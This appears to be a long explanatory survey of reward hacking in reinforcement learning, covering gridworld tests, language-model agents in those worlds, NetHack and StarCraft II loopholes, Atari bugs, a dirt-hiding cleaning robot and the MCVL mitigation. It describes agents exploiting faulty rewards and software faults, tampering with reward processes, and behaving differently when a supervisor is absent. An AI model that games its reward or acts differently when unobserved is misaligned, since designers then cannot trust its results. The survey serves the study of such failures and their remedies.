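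Staying in the bucket earns the maximum reward, and both Rainbow and A2C learned to use it. Unlike in the boat race, the unintended policy earns strictly more reward than the intended one, because even an agent that waters diligently will usually have a few dry plants. The reward formula would work if the observations were accurate. A cleaning robot that earned reward for seeing no dirt would have a similar reason to hide the dirt.

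### Whether the agents are to blame

One could object that these tests are unfair because the agents did what they were rewarded for, then scored poorly on a measure that nobody had shown them. Leike and colleagues themselves ask how an agent could know that the bucket is a cheat and not an ingenious solution, like turning on a sprinkler that waters every plant.

They agree that the agents are not at fault, and they expected both algorithms to fail. The tests are meant to show how a faulty reward affects an agent's behaviour, and to compare methods that might do better. They want agents to follow the spirit of an objective rather than the letter, because designers will keep making mistakes in their rewards. A good method might use a general rule, such as favouring actions the agent can undo, or ask people for advice. Training on the hidden measure would not count, and neither would giving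 the agent feedback on its behaviour in the test world.

This answer seems right, though it changes what a low hidden score means. A plain DQN learns only from its reward, so the score is evidence about the reward, not about the agent's quality. The score tests the agent only if the agent has some other way to work out what the designer meant.

Leike and colleagues also give a reason to take specification problems more seriously than *robustness problems*, in which the reward is right but something else, such as a change in the layout, makes it hard to earn. An agent that handles a changed layout better earns more reward, so training pushes it to improve, but nothing in training pushes an agent to correct a faulty reward.

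### Language models in the same worlds

Language models are also trained on a lot of text about races and gardens, so they might infer the intended goal from the board. Two papers from 2026 tested this.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four models from 2025 a text version of the worlds. Episodes lasted 50 moves, half the original length. The last two rows of the table show what the two boat race policies would earn in 50 moves.

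| | Boat race: reward | Boat race: hidden measure | Tomatoes: reward | Tomatoes: hidden measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −19.0 | −14.0 | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.9 | −9.1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Laps throughout | 25 | 50 | – | – |
| Back and forth on one arrow | 25 | 0 | – | – |

Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which reasons at length before each move, drove nearly perfect laps. GPT-5-mini sometimes got stuck stepping on and off an arrow, and in one episode it continued after writing in its reasoning that it had been oscillating. Çağatan and Zhao count this as reward hacking that appears without any training.

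That reading is doubtful, because the prompts did not mention rewards, and a model cannot deliberately exploit a reward it doesn't know about. Each model received only the board, its own symbol, the four possible moves and its last few steps. The researchers left out the rest so that the models would not recognise a well-known test. GPT-5-mini's reward was also far below the 25 points that steady exploitation would earn, and two of the models lost points overall. These low scores look more like confusion about what to do. When the researchers told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0, still less than half the maximum, so it was also bad at steering.

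A high hidden score can also be an accident. In another world, a square on the way to the goal may switch the agent off, and the agent should not try to prevent this. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a very good hidden score there, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the switch-off square for an item to collect.

The training experiments in the same paper are stronger evidence. Çağatan and Zhao trained four smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, on the visible reward. They used GRPO, a method in which a model attempts the same task several times and the attempts that score above the group's average are reinforced. Before training, every model had a negative reward and a negative hidden score in the boat race. During training, they learned the back-and-forth loop. The two largest reached a reward of about 22 out of 25, with a hidden score near 0. The researchers had to stop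 the largest model's training before it had fully settled.

The models settled on the loop before they ever tried laps, which Çağatan and Zhao call an exploration failure. But the fault is in the reward, because a lap earns no more than the loop. Even if a model had discovered laps, the reward would not have favored them, so better exploration would not necessarily have fixed the problem.

In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) did tell models the visible rules. He named the game "Boat Race" in the prompt, gave the values of arrows and moves, and asked for as much reward as possible in 20 moves. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash both drove perfect laps, for a reward of 10 and a hidden score of 20. Stepping back and forth would also have earned 10, so the reward left the choice open. The models chose what the designers wanted, perhaps helped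 by the game's name. This resembles the "common sense" that Clark and Amodei hoped an agent might bring from other games.

The models did worse when the intended behaviour earned less reward. In a world with a box in the way, the shortest route to the goal pushes the box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. That route earns 45 points, while a route that leaves the box movable earns 43. The hidden measure deducts 10 for the trapped box. Gemini took the shortest route every time, and Claude typically did so in two attempts out of three. Their choice is understandable, since the prompt didn't mention protecting the box. After Gallego added a warning for each dangerous action, without explaining why it was dangerous, both models usually learned to take the longer route.

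Gallego also had the models review their past attempts and rewrite their own instructions, using only the visible reward. In the boat race, Claude's median visible reward fell from 10 to −5, and its hidden score from 20 to −10. Because the visible reward also fell, the model was not exploiting it, although Gallego describes the result as reward hacking. One possible cause of the drop is that the standard prompt asked the model to reach a goal marked G, which the boat race doesn't have.

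### NetHack and StarCraft II

Similar behaviour turned up in two much larger games. NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987 in which the player must descend through many levels, retrieve an amulet and carry it back to the surface, which is called Ascension. Dharna and colleagues explain that Ascension is so rare that an agent rewarded only for it would have nothing to learn from, as with the first key in Montezuma's Revenge. Researchers therefore usually train agents on the game's score, which also rewards killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper.

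In a NetHack competition in 2021, many of the high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and repeatedly killed monsters there instead of progressing towards Ascension. The account does not specify their algorithms. The score itself is less clearly to blame than in CoastRunners. Deeper levels also earn points but are more dangerous, so a stronger player might score more by descending. An agent that would soon die further down may have scored best by staying near the top.

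The StarCraft II case is closer to the boat race. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a set of small battles in which a separate learning agent controls each unit of an army. Mikayel Samvelyan and his colleagues rewarded the agents for damage to enemy units, measured as lost hit points or shield points. But units of one race, the Protoss, regain their shields over time. Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to let a Protoss unit's shield recover and then damage it again, even when they could have destroyed the unit.

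Suppose an enemy has 100 hit points and 50 shield points, and each point of damage earns one point. Destroying the enemy at once earns 150 points, while letting its fully drained shield recharge three times first earns 300. The agents could collect the same reward again because they lost no points when the enemy recovered, just as the boat keeps the 3 points it earned by stepping on an arrow when it steps back off. Deducting a point for every shield point regained would have made the cycle worthless. After a patch closed the loophole, the agents found a way to break the simulator.

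## Q*bert and Asterix: points gained and lost through software faults

Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that the StarCraft II agents learned to run off the battlefield, outside the area where the training software controlled them. StarCraft's built-in computer player, which was fairly good, then took over and fought for them. The account does not name the learning algorithm. These experiments had no extra reward for damage, so the fault was in the software that ran the battles, not in the reward. The researchers fixed it by changing what happened at the boundary. If they had penalised the agents for leaving instead, Dharna and colleagues would have classed the case as a faulty reward, so the two categories are close.

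An Atari agent depends on at least three programs: the game, the emulator that runs it, and the ALE code that reads the score. A fault in any of them can wrongly add points to the agent's score or remove them.

### The flashing pyramid in Q\*bert

In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, and each cube changes colour when the player lands on it. A level ends when every cube has changed. An enemy called Coily chases the player.

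Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained agents on the Atari 2600 version with an evolution strategy instead of Q-learning. Their network had nearly the same structure as the 2015 DQN's, but its outputs did not estimate future reward. In each round, the program made 798 copies of the network, added random noise to each copy's weights, and let every copy play one game. It then ranked the copies by score and started the next round from a weighted average of the best 50. The top copy counted for about 8% of that average, however large its lead. The method used no discounting or reward clipping, and each game included all the player's lives.

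One agent completed the first level and then began jumping from cube to cube, apparently at random. For reasons Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain, the game did not move on to the second level. The cubes flashed, and the score climbed to nearly a million before time ran out.

The agent did not always trigger the bug. The same network played 30 test games that differed only in a short random delay at the start, and it scored poorly in 22 of them. Its mean score over the 30 games was 263,242 points, with a standard deviation of 433,050. Probably no single game scored close to that mean, since eight games of about 970,000 points and 22 of about 6,000 would give a similar mean and standard deviation. Two other training runs with the same settings averaged 16,673 and 5,137 points.

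Chrabaszcz and colleagues also describe an agent that waited until Coily was next to it and then jumped off the pyramid, and Coily followed. The agent lost a life, but the points for killing Coily earned it a new one, and it kept repeating the cycle. The Atari Compendium, a reference site for Atari games, instead lists this as a bug in which the player does not lose a life. The trick is a scoring loophole much like the one in Road Runner if the researchers are right, but a software fault if the site is right.

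### A possible cause

In a thread started by mckafka99 (2018) on AtariAge, a forum for Atari enthusiasts, one player recalled running into the flashing pyramid often enough to recognise it as a bug, though never reliably. This contradicts the BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game*, which reported that no human player was believed to have found these tricks. Another player reproduced the bug on a real console, so the emulator is probably not the cause. Warren Davis, who worked on the original arcade game, told the BBC that he would not expect this behaviour in the arcade version. The fault therefore seems to lie in the program written for the Atari 2600.

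In 2020, a hobbyist proposed a cause in a thread started by LS650 (2018). At the end of a level, a timer counts down while the game awards bonus points. The timer sits in memory directly after a list of the enemies' horizontal positions, one for each row they can occupy. Coily sometimes moves two squares at once, and if he does this near the bottom of the pyramid as the level ends, he lands in a row that does not exist. The game then stores his position in the next memory location, which holds the timer, and keeps overwriting it so that the countdown never reaches zero.

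The hobbyist had not tested this theory, but it fits the bug's sensitivity to timing. According to the Atari Compendium, a player who repeats the agent's moves must also pause slightly before the first jump after completing the level, or the next level starts normally. That may be why the agent failed in most of its test games.

This error, in which a program writes past the end of a list, is called a buffer overflow. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had already described a hypothetical agent that discovers one in its reward function, and noted that to the agent this would be "simply how the environment works". The evolution strategy received only each game's score, which did not show whether the points came from good play or a stuck timer.

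### R2D3 and the wall sensor

R2D3, a member of the DQN family, found a bug in a task its developers had built. In *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2019) gave the agent a network that can retain information from earlier observations and, as with DQfD, trained it partly on recordings of human play. They tested it on eight tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world. In each task, the agent has to reach a large apple.

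In the Wall Sensor Stack task, the apple is behind a door that stays open only while a block touches a sensor on the wall. The agent is supposed to stack its two blocks so that one rests against the sensor, then walk through the door, as all the human demonstrators did. R2D3 instead pressed a block against the sensor in a precise way that left the sensor on after the block was no longer touching it.

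The recordings may have helped the agent find the bug. They showed R2D3 how to bring a block to the sensor, and the same agent without recordings never earned any reward on the eight tasks. The recordings did not limit R2D3 to the human method, since it trained best on this task when only about one record in 256 came from a person.

Discounting also favours a shortcut. The demonstrators took an average of 521 frames on this task, but only 280 on a similar one that needs no stacking. At two frames per decision and a discount factor of 0.997, the apple keeps about 46% of its value after 521 frames and 66% after 280. If the bug saved that much time, using it brought a considerably higher discounted reward than stacking.

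An appendix to the paper describes the agent's scores on this task as superhuman, but the main text does not list the task among the four on which R2D3 beat the average demonstrator. This may be because only one of the five training runs learned the task. If the other four scored zero, the average would be a fifth of the successful run's score.

Gulcehre and colleagues then fixed the bug and confirmed that the agent could learn to stack the blocks. They did not need to change the reward for reaching the apple.

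### A million points become zero

In Asterix, a software fault makes a very good agent look erratic. The game's score returns to 0 when it reaches one million. Since the reward is the change in score, the agent then receives a reward of about −1,000,000. For example, if an agent with 999,950 points earns 100 more, the counter shows 50 and the reward is −999,900 instead of 100.

Toromanoff and colleagues ran into this problem while training Rainbow. Its scores rose to a million and then jumped between 0 and a million. The agent was playing almost perfectly and passing a million several times in a game, although the scores made it look as if it had forgotten how to play. The published Asterix results for Rainbow and Ape-X show the same pattern, and the researchers found the same fault in Video Pinball and Defender. Rollover can also reverse a comparison between agents, because one that earns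 1,050,000 points gets a recorded score of 50,000 and ranks below a weaker agent that earns 900,000.

The fault distorts the recorded score much more than the training, because reward clipping turns a reward of −999,900 into −1. On DQfD's logarithmic scale, the penalty would be −13.8. An agent trained on actual points, using Pop-Art for example, would receive the full penalty, and its best policy might be to stop scoring just short of a million. Clipping protects the training here, although it spoils the reward in Bowling.

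### Games that freeze

BattleZone sometimes freezes permanently. Toromanoff and colleagues found that after a freeze, even 20 hours of random actions earned no reward and did not end the game. They attribute this to a bug in the emulator that also affects Yars' Revenge, though less often. They found the bug by chance after removing the usual time limit on games, and they suspect that other games have similar faults.

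A single freeze can ruin a training run by filling the replay memory with records of a stuck game. At 15 decisions per second, a memory of a million records holds about 18.5 hours of play, so a 20-hour freeze would replace all of it. Toromanoff and colleagues recommend a five-minute limit on play without reward, under which a freeze would add only 4,500 records, less than half a percent of the memory.

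### How researchers notice a fault

Toromanoff and colleagues recommend treating any reward below −1,000 as a probable rollover and ignoring it, because none of the 61 games they tested has a genuine reward that low.

Neither of their rules would catch the Q\*bert bug, which produces a steady stream of points. The spread of the scores is a better clue to that bug, since a standard deviation larger than the average suggests that the agent plays very differently from one game to the next. The rate of scoring can also expose an error. Toromanoff and colleagues consider a published Atlantis score of 2,311,815 almost certainly wrong because it seems impossible to reach in the 30 minutes allowed. They suspect a mistake about the time limit, not a bug.

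Some faults produce no suspicious numbers. In the StarCraft II experiments, the reward rose steadily, and the researchers thought training was going well until they looked at how the agents behaved. Chrabaszcz and colleagues also discovered what their Q\*bert agents were doing by watching them play.

### Exploiting a fault and changing the reward process

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes *reward gaming* from *reward tampering*. In reward gaming, an agent exploits a reward function that gives high reward to the wrong behaviour, as the boat did in CoastRunners. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward, for example by altering the program's code or the place in memory that holds the reward.

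A theoretical example of tampering in a video game comes from Super Mario World, where a player can make the console run arbitrary code from inside the game. An agent could in principle use this to program a higher score for itself. Leike and colleagues call the existing examples of tampering "somewhat contrived" and say that how much it matters in practice may depend on how carefully people write the software. Krakovna and colleagues add that designers usually assume an agent cannot affect its own task specification. That assumption holds in a sealed-off simulator, but an agent in the real world might be able to reach the computer that stores its reward.

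R2D3 tricked a sensor but did reach the apple, so it did not tamper with its reward. The Q\*bert agent is harder to classify. If the hobbyist's theory is correct, its moves made the game overwrite the memory location that decides how long the bonus lasts. They did not overwrite the score, and the game's ordinary code added every point. Whether this is tampering depends on whether the timer counts as part of the process that computes the reward.

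Leike and colleagues distinguish reward gaming from reward tampering because the remedies may differ. Gaming may require a more accurate reward, and tampering may require more secure software and hardware. Software faults don't fit this distinction neatly, because the natural repair in both Q\*bert and Wall Sensor Stack is to fix the program, even though neither agent altered its reward directly.

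### Whether exploiting a bug is a failure

Chrabaszcz and colleagues list the Q\*bert bug among their paper's contributions, and Gulcehre and colleagues present R2D3's trick as evidence that the agent can discover strategies its demonstrators did not know. Treating these as achievements is reasonable if the only task is to score. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines reward hacking as what happens when optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. If the score is the true reward, no way of earning points can be reward hacking.

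Rollover makes it difficult to treat the recorded score as the goal. An agent that earns 1,050,000 points in Asterix ends with a lower recorded score than one that stops at 900,000. Toromanoff and colleagues ignore the negative reward at rollover because it does not reflect how well the agent played. By the same reasoning, points gained through a fault should not count either. Researchers evidently want the score that the game would give if it worked properly, which can differ from the number the program returns.

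Skalse and colleagues call a proxy reward "unhackable" if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. They prove that when every policy is allowed, including those that act partly at random, a proxy is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant or both rank all policies identically. The proof does not show that a particular learner will find a policy that raises the proxy return while lowering the true one, and four of the five R2D3 runs never found the sensor bug.

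Exploiting a bug also makes a score less useful for comparing algorithms. The Q\*bert agent's average score was about 16 times that of the next-best run, but nearly all of its points came from games in which it was still on the first pyramid.

Krakovna and colleagues argue that such faults matter outside simulators too, because the underlying problem is a false assumption by the designer, which can occur anywhere. For example, the designer of a traffic-control system might assume that the routing software has no security holes, and the system could find one and exploit it.

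## A cleaning robot that hides dirt: a controlled experiment

In most of the cases so far, researchers discovered a wrong assumption only after an agent had exploited it. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) deliberately built a wrong assumption into the reward. A simulated cleaning robot earns reward based on a sensor that reads covered dirt as clean. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had described a similar robot as a thought experiment. If it earned reward for an office free of messes, it might cover them with something it could not see through, or disable its own vision. Osei's robot is a small DQN in a world simple enough for a reader to account for every point of reward.

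### The grid and its two rewards

The world is a five-by-five grid with four squares of dirt and one bin. The robot has six actions: moving in each of four directions, vacuuming, and covering dirt with a rug. Vacuuming picks up the dirt on the robot's square or, if the robot is on the bin, empties the robot's load into it. The robot can hold only one unit of dirt, so cleaning everything takes four trips. An episode lasts 40 steps.

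The sensor counts the squares that do not look dirty:

$$R^{\text{sensor}}_t = \text{number of squares that are empty or covered at step } t$$

The bin is neither, so the reading starts at 20 and can reach 24. The network trains on the change in the reading from one step to the next, which gives it 1 point whenever a dirty square disappears from view. The intended goal is to get dirt into the bin:

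$$R^{\text{true}}_t = 1 \text{ if the robot empties dirt into the bin at step } t, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

Like the hidden performance measure in the boat race, this number plays no part in training.

Covering a square with a rug earns the same point as vacuuming it, and the trip to the bin earns nothing. A robot that vacuums must still make the trip, because it has to empty itself before it can vacuum again. It can reach 24 points this way, but the trips take time. Suppose two dirty squares are two steps apart and the bin is four steps from each. After covering one square, a robot needs three decisions to cover the other. After vacuuming one, it needs ten decisions to empty itself at the bin and vacuum the other. At Osei's discount factor of 0.95, the second point is worth 0.86 if the robot covers the squares and 0.60 if it vacuums them. Discounting therefore makes hiding the dirt the better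 policy, whereas without it the two policies would tie as long as the vacuuming robot finished in time.

Before training anything, Osei wrote two policies by hand and ran them on 20 random layouts. Their sensor readings were almost the same. The policy that covered all the dirt it stood on reached 24 every time and delivered nothing, while the policy that always went to the bin averaged 23.9 and delivered 3.6 units.

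### Two covered squares and no deliveries

The DQN has two layers of 128 units. Its input is 126 numbers that describe the contents of each square, the robot's position, and whether the robot is carrying dirt. It trained for 500 episodes on one fixed layout, and the share of random actions fell from 100% to 5% over the first 300. In a final episode without random actions, the robot covered two squares and delivered no dirt, ending with a sensor reading of 23 and a true reward of 0.

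These figures do not quite add up. Osei also gives the agent's total of sensor points as 2, which matches the two rugs, but 20 clean squares at the start plus 2 makes 22. If the reading was 23, the robot must have earned a third point in the only other way possible, by vacuuming up some dirt, and finished the episode still holding it. That would fit Osei's statement that the network discovered two ways to exploit the sensor, covering dirt and picking it up without delivering it. If the total was 2, the final policy used only the rugs. The true reward is 0 in both cases, so the discrepancy does not affect the main result.

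By the test that Jueng's pit experiments suggested, the fault is in the reward, because a robot can earn the maximum reward from the sensor without delivering anything. The network did not learn even this way of earning reward perfectly, since it left at least one dirty square in view.

### Rewarding progress without changing the best policy

Only four of the 25 squares hold dirt, so random moves earn little. Osei therefore added reward shaping to the reward from the sensor, giving the network extra points for moving towards the dirt or the bin. This needs checking, because shaping can create an exploit of its own.

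Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe to add. Klassen (2016), in a set of slides on their paper with the same title, gives an example of an unsafe one. A bicycle has to reach a goal, losing 1 point for every move and earning 100 for arriving. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal. Riding one step forward and one step back now earns 2 − 1 = 1 point, so without discounting, an agent can collect more than 100 points by repeating these two steps and never arriving. Klassen also quotes a similar result from a real experiment. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal, with no penalty for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

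Potential-based shaping, which the boat race reward did not use, prevents this because the extra reward for each move depends only on the change in potential, $\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. If the bicycle's potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, shaping adds 3 to the reward for that step and subtracts 3 for a step away. A step forward and a step back then earn 2 − 4 = −2 in total, the same as without shaping.

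To see why the best policy stays the same in general, take the Bellman equation for the original reward and subtract Φ(s) from both sides. Then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the average:

$$Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[r+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)+\gamma\max_{a'}\big(Q^*(s',a')-\Phi(s')\big)\right]$$

The first three terms in the brackets are the original reward plus the shaping. The equation is therefore the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with $Q^*-\Phi$ in place of $Q^*$. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the action that was best before is still best. Ng and colleagues also prove that an extra reward of any other form may change the best policy unless one assumes more about the task.

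Shaping does change where a learner starts. Wiewiora (2011) proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for Q-learning with a table, shaping has the same effect as adding Φ(s) to the initial estimates and training on the unshaped reward. A potential can therefore make some behaviour easier to find, and Osei's potential may have done this for covering.

Osei's potential is minus the distance to the nearest dirt or, when the robot is carrying dirt, minus the distance to the bin and then to the next dirt. The program multiplies this potential by 0.2. In the layout described earlier, covering a square lowers the scaled potential from 0 to −0.4, while vacuuming it lowers the potential to −1.6. With the sensor's point and the discount included, the immediate reward is 0.62 for covering and −0.52 for vacuuming. The robot recovers the difference on its way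 to the bin and afterwards, so the best policy is unaffected, but a network that has not yet learned about those later rewards will rate covering higher. Osei's statement that nothing directed the agent towards either exploit is therefore true of the best policy but doubtful for the early stages of learning.

The guarantee also has a condition, although Osei treats it as unconditional. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the shaping rewards in an episode that stops after $N$ steps. The potentials of all the states in between cancel, which leaves

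$$\text{shaped return} = \text{original return} + \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every policy starts from the same $s_0$, so that term is harmless. The last state $s_N$ depends on what the agent does, so its potential can change which policy is best. Grześ gives an example with two possible endings. One earns 100 points and has a potential of 10, and the other earns nothing but has a potential of 1,000. At a discount factor of 0.95, the shaped rewards are 109.5 and 950, so an agent maximizing the shaped reward would choose the ending that earns nothing. Setting the potential to 0 in whichever state an episode stops solves this problem.

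Osei's episodes stop after 40 steps, so the condition applies. But a leftover potential would have little effect. On the last step, each square of distance changes the reward by 0.19, compared with 1 for a sensor point. That could affect the robot's last few moves, but it is far too small to explain why hiding dirt is rewarded.

### Sensor total equals true total plus cost

To repair the agent, Osei defines a *cost*, which rises by 1 each time the robot covers dirt and by 1 more if it is still carrying dirt at step 40. The cost turns out to measure the sensor's error exactly. Each unit of dirt can end up in one of four ways:

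| What happens to a unit of dirt | Sensor points | True reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot covers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The robot delivers it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The robot is still holding it at the end | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The robot never touches it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the sensor points equal the true reward plus the cost. Adding up the rows for all four units gives

$$\text{sensor total} = \text{true total} + \text{cost total}$$

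Osei's proof leaves out the untouched dirt, but it still holds because that dirt adds 0 to each total. The hand-written honest policy illustrates the identity. On average, it gained 3.9 sensor points and delivered 3.6 units of dirt, so it must have been carrying the remaining 0.3 units when time ran out.

Suppose the designer now puts a hard limit $K$ on the cost, for example by ending an episode or blocking the offending action once the robot reaches it. Rearranging the identity gives

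$$\text{true total} \ge \text{sensor total} - K$$

This holds in every episode, not only on average. With a limit of 1, a robot that gains 4 sensor points must have delivered at least 3 units.

The bound ties the true reward to the sensor but does not require the robot to clean anything. A robot that never moves satisfies it because both sides total 0. The bound also depends on the table being complete. If the robot could push dirt under a cupboard, it would earn a sensor point with no delivery and no penalty, and both the identity and the bound would fail. Osei acknowledges that a world without such separate outcomes would need a different argument.

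### The repaired agent

Osei did not test a hard limit. The repaired agent instead loses 2 points of training reward for each unit of cost. Leaving aside shaping and discounting, the identity shows what this does:

$$\text{sensor total} - 2\times\text{cost total} = \text{true total} - \text{cost total}$$

Delivering a unit is now worth 1 and covering it is worth −1. With a penalty of 1 instead of 2, the total would equal the true reward.

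Osei stresses that the agent never trains on the true reward, but anyone who can compute the cost can work out the true total by subtraction. In practice, the cost might still be easier to measure, since a robot's log would record each use of the cover action, while checking the bin might take another sensor. However, the designer has to know about an exploit before penalising it. Osei knew about this one in advance, having built it in, but in the StarCraft II battles, the agents found another loophole after the designers closed the first.

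The penalty also does not help the robot find the bin. A single random action can cover dirt, but delivering it to the bin takes a series of correct actions. Osei therefore recorded 20 episodes of cleaning without hiding dirt before training, kept them permanently in a separate memory, and drew half of every training batch from them.

| | Sensor reward only | Repaired agent |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty per unit of cost | 0 | 2 |
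| Honest recordings | none | half of each batch |
| Training episodes | 500 | 800 |
| Final sensor reading | 23 | 23 |
| Sensor points, as reported | 2 | 3 |
| Units delivered | 0 | 2 |
| Cover actions | 2 | 0 |
| Cost | 2 | 1 |

The repaired agent stopped covering dirt and delivered two of the four units. Its cost was 1 with no cover actions, so it finished the episode still holding a third unit. It never touched the fourth. Osei nevertheless describes its policy as entirely free of both concealment and abandonment. The sensor reading of 23 again overstates what the robot did, but by one unit instead of two or three.

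Osei attributes the missing deliveries to inefficient movement near the edges of the grid. This is plausible, but the training reward also gives the robot only a weak reason to finish a delivery, because the penalty for holding dirt comes at step 40. With 30 steps left, its present value is

$$2 \times 0.95^{30} \approx 0.43$$

Picking up the dirt earns 1 point immediately. If at least 14 steps remain, picking up a unit and never delivering it is worth more under this reward than leaving it on the floor. Delivering it is better still, since the robot avoids the penalty and can vacuum again. None of the network's 126 inputs gives the current step, so it cannot distinguish step 39 from step 5 if the grid looks the same, and it cannot predict when the penalty will come.

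A larger doubt is which change caused the improvement. The repaired agent had a penalty, recordings and 300 extra episodes, and Osei does not test them separately. An earlier version of the agent kept the recordings in the ordinary replay memory, which holds 10,000 steps, or 250 episodes. New experience eventually overwrote them, and the agent's true reward then fell back towards that of the unrepaired agent, so the penalty was evidently not enough by itself. It may still have been necessary, because without it the best policy is to cover the dirt, and recordings of human play did not stop DQfD from exploiting Road Runner.

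Two more training runs would help settle this, one with the recordings but no penalty and one with the penalty but no recordings. The robot in the second run might well learn to do nothing, as the agents in Tennis did, because covering dirt would lose points and the robot rarely reaches the bin by chance. The published results come from one layout and one final episode for each agent, and Osei does not claim that the repair would transfer to other layouts.

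### Choosing which experiences to learn from

In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) leave the faulty reward in place and control what enters the replay memory, so nobody has to write penalties for particular exploits. They built one version of their method, MCVL, on Double DQN and another on TD3, which learns a policy directly and is not a DQN.

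The agent first trains on records without exploits, and a second network learns from those records to predict the reward for each state and action. When a later reward differs noticeably from the prediction, the program tests the new record before storing it.

It makes two copies of the agent's Q-network and gives each the same amount of further training, usually 5,000 updates in the gridworlds. One copy sees the new record in every batch, and the other never sees it. The program then lets both copies play from the same starting positions and scores their play with

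$$\hat G = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\,\hat r_t + \gamma^n Q(s_n,a_n)$$

Here $\hat r_t$ is the predicted reward, and the Q-value at the end stands for all rewards after step $n$. Both come from the agent's networks before the new record. If the copy that trained on the record scores at least as well as the other copy, the program stores the record. Otherwise it discards it and restarts the episode.

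In Box Moving, the researchers' own test world, an agent moves up and down a corridor, and stepping on an arrow pushes a box in the arrow's direction. The designers want the box to go up. A faulty square at the bottom gives the agent 5 points each time it presses it, but to keep pressing it, the agent has to use the down arrows, which push the box the wrong way. When the agent first receives the 5 points, the copy trained on that record learns to return to the faulty square. But the reward predictor's training included no reward from that square, so it gives the copy a low score for pushing the box down, and the program rejects the record.

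Rejecting every unexpected reward would also block real improvement. In a control version, the 5-point square is at the top, where it does not interfere with moving the box up. Opryshko and colleagues report that MCVL accepted the records with this reward and learned the best policy. A simpler rule, which discarded every record with an unexpected reward, lost useful information and did worse.

Comparing the agent before and after a single update did not reliably prevent exploits either, because one update hardly changes what the agent does. By the time its behaviour changes, its value estimates already favour the exploit. The researchers also replaced the reward in each rejected record with a large penalty, which resembles Osei's repair. This worked less well than discarding the records. The penalised records stayed in the memory and made the copies less likely to learn the exploit, so the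 test could no longer show where a new record would lead.

### Results and limits of the method

Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on four gridworlds, including tomato watering, and on three simulated robots with added sensor faults or hidden reward buttons. They trained each agent ten times per task. Ordinary Double DQN and TD3 learned to exploit the faults, while MCVL performed about as well on the true reward as an agent trained on it.

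They also prove that if the estimated return of each copy is within ε of its true return, accepting a record can lower the true return by at most 2ε compared with training without it. Unlike Osei's bound, which is exact but holds in only one grid, this one applies to any task. However, it depends on how accurate the estimates are, and nothing ensures their accuracy.

The accuracy depends on the early records without exploits. In Box Moving, 300 training steps on such records were enough in all ten runs, but without any, MCVL did no better than ordinary Double DQN. The researchers obtained the records for each gridworld by building a safe version without the faulty square, bucket or other loophole. This requires knowing what to remove, so the method still uses knowledge of the exploit, although the reward does not include it. The simulated robots are a better test of whether the method works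 without that knowledge, because records of random play were enough there. Random movements almost never trigger the faults.

Random play would not supply clean records in Osei's grid, because a robot acting at random covers dirt about as readily as it vacuums it. To get clean records, the designer would have to remove the rugs. But without rugs, the plain sensor reward is already nearly right, because the robot can reach a reading of 24 only by delivering three units and picking up the fourth.

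Tomato watering is the task most like hiding dirt, because a robot with a bucket over its head sees every plant as watered. MCVL avoided the bucket only when the program scored the two copies with a model that tracked the real state of the plants. A designer with such a model could also use it to compute a correct reward.

To check whether the elaborate test was needed, Opryshko and colleagues stopped updating the reward predictor after the initial training, let the agent learn from its predictions instead of the observed rewards, and accepted every record. This much simpler method matched the agent trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. The test clearly mattered in another task, Absent Supervisor, where the designers never want the agent to take a shortcut, but the shortcut carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. Without the test, nine of ten runs did worse there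 than the worst run of the agent trained on the true reward. Even with the test, detection became less consistent when the researchers made a purely visual change, drawing ten supervisors on the board instead of one.

MCVL also cannot correct a reward that is wrong from the start. In CoastRunners, ordinary driving already earns points for hitting targets, so the predictor would learn that targets are valuable and give circling a high score. Opryshko and colleagues use this example and present MCVL as an addition to better reward design, including potential-based shaping. In the robot simulations, training with MCVL took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

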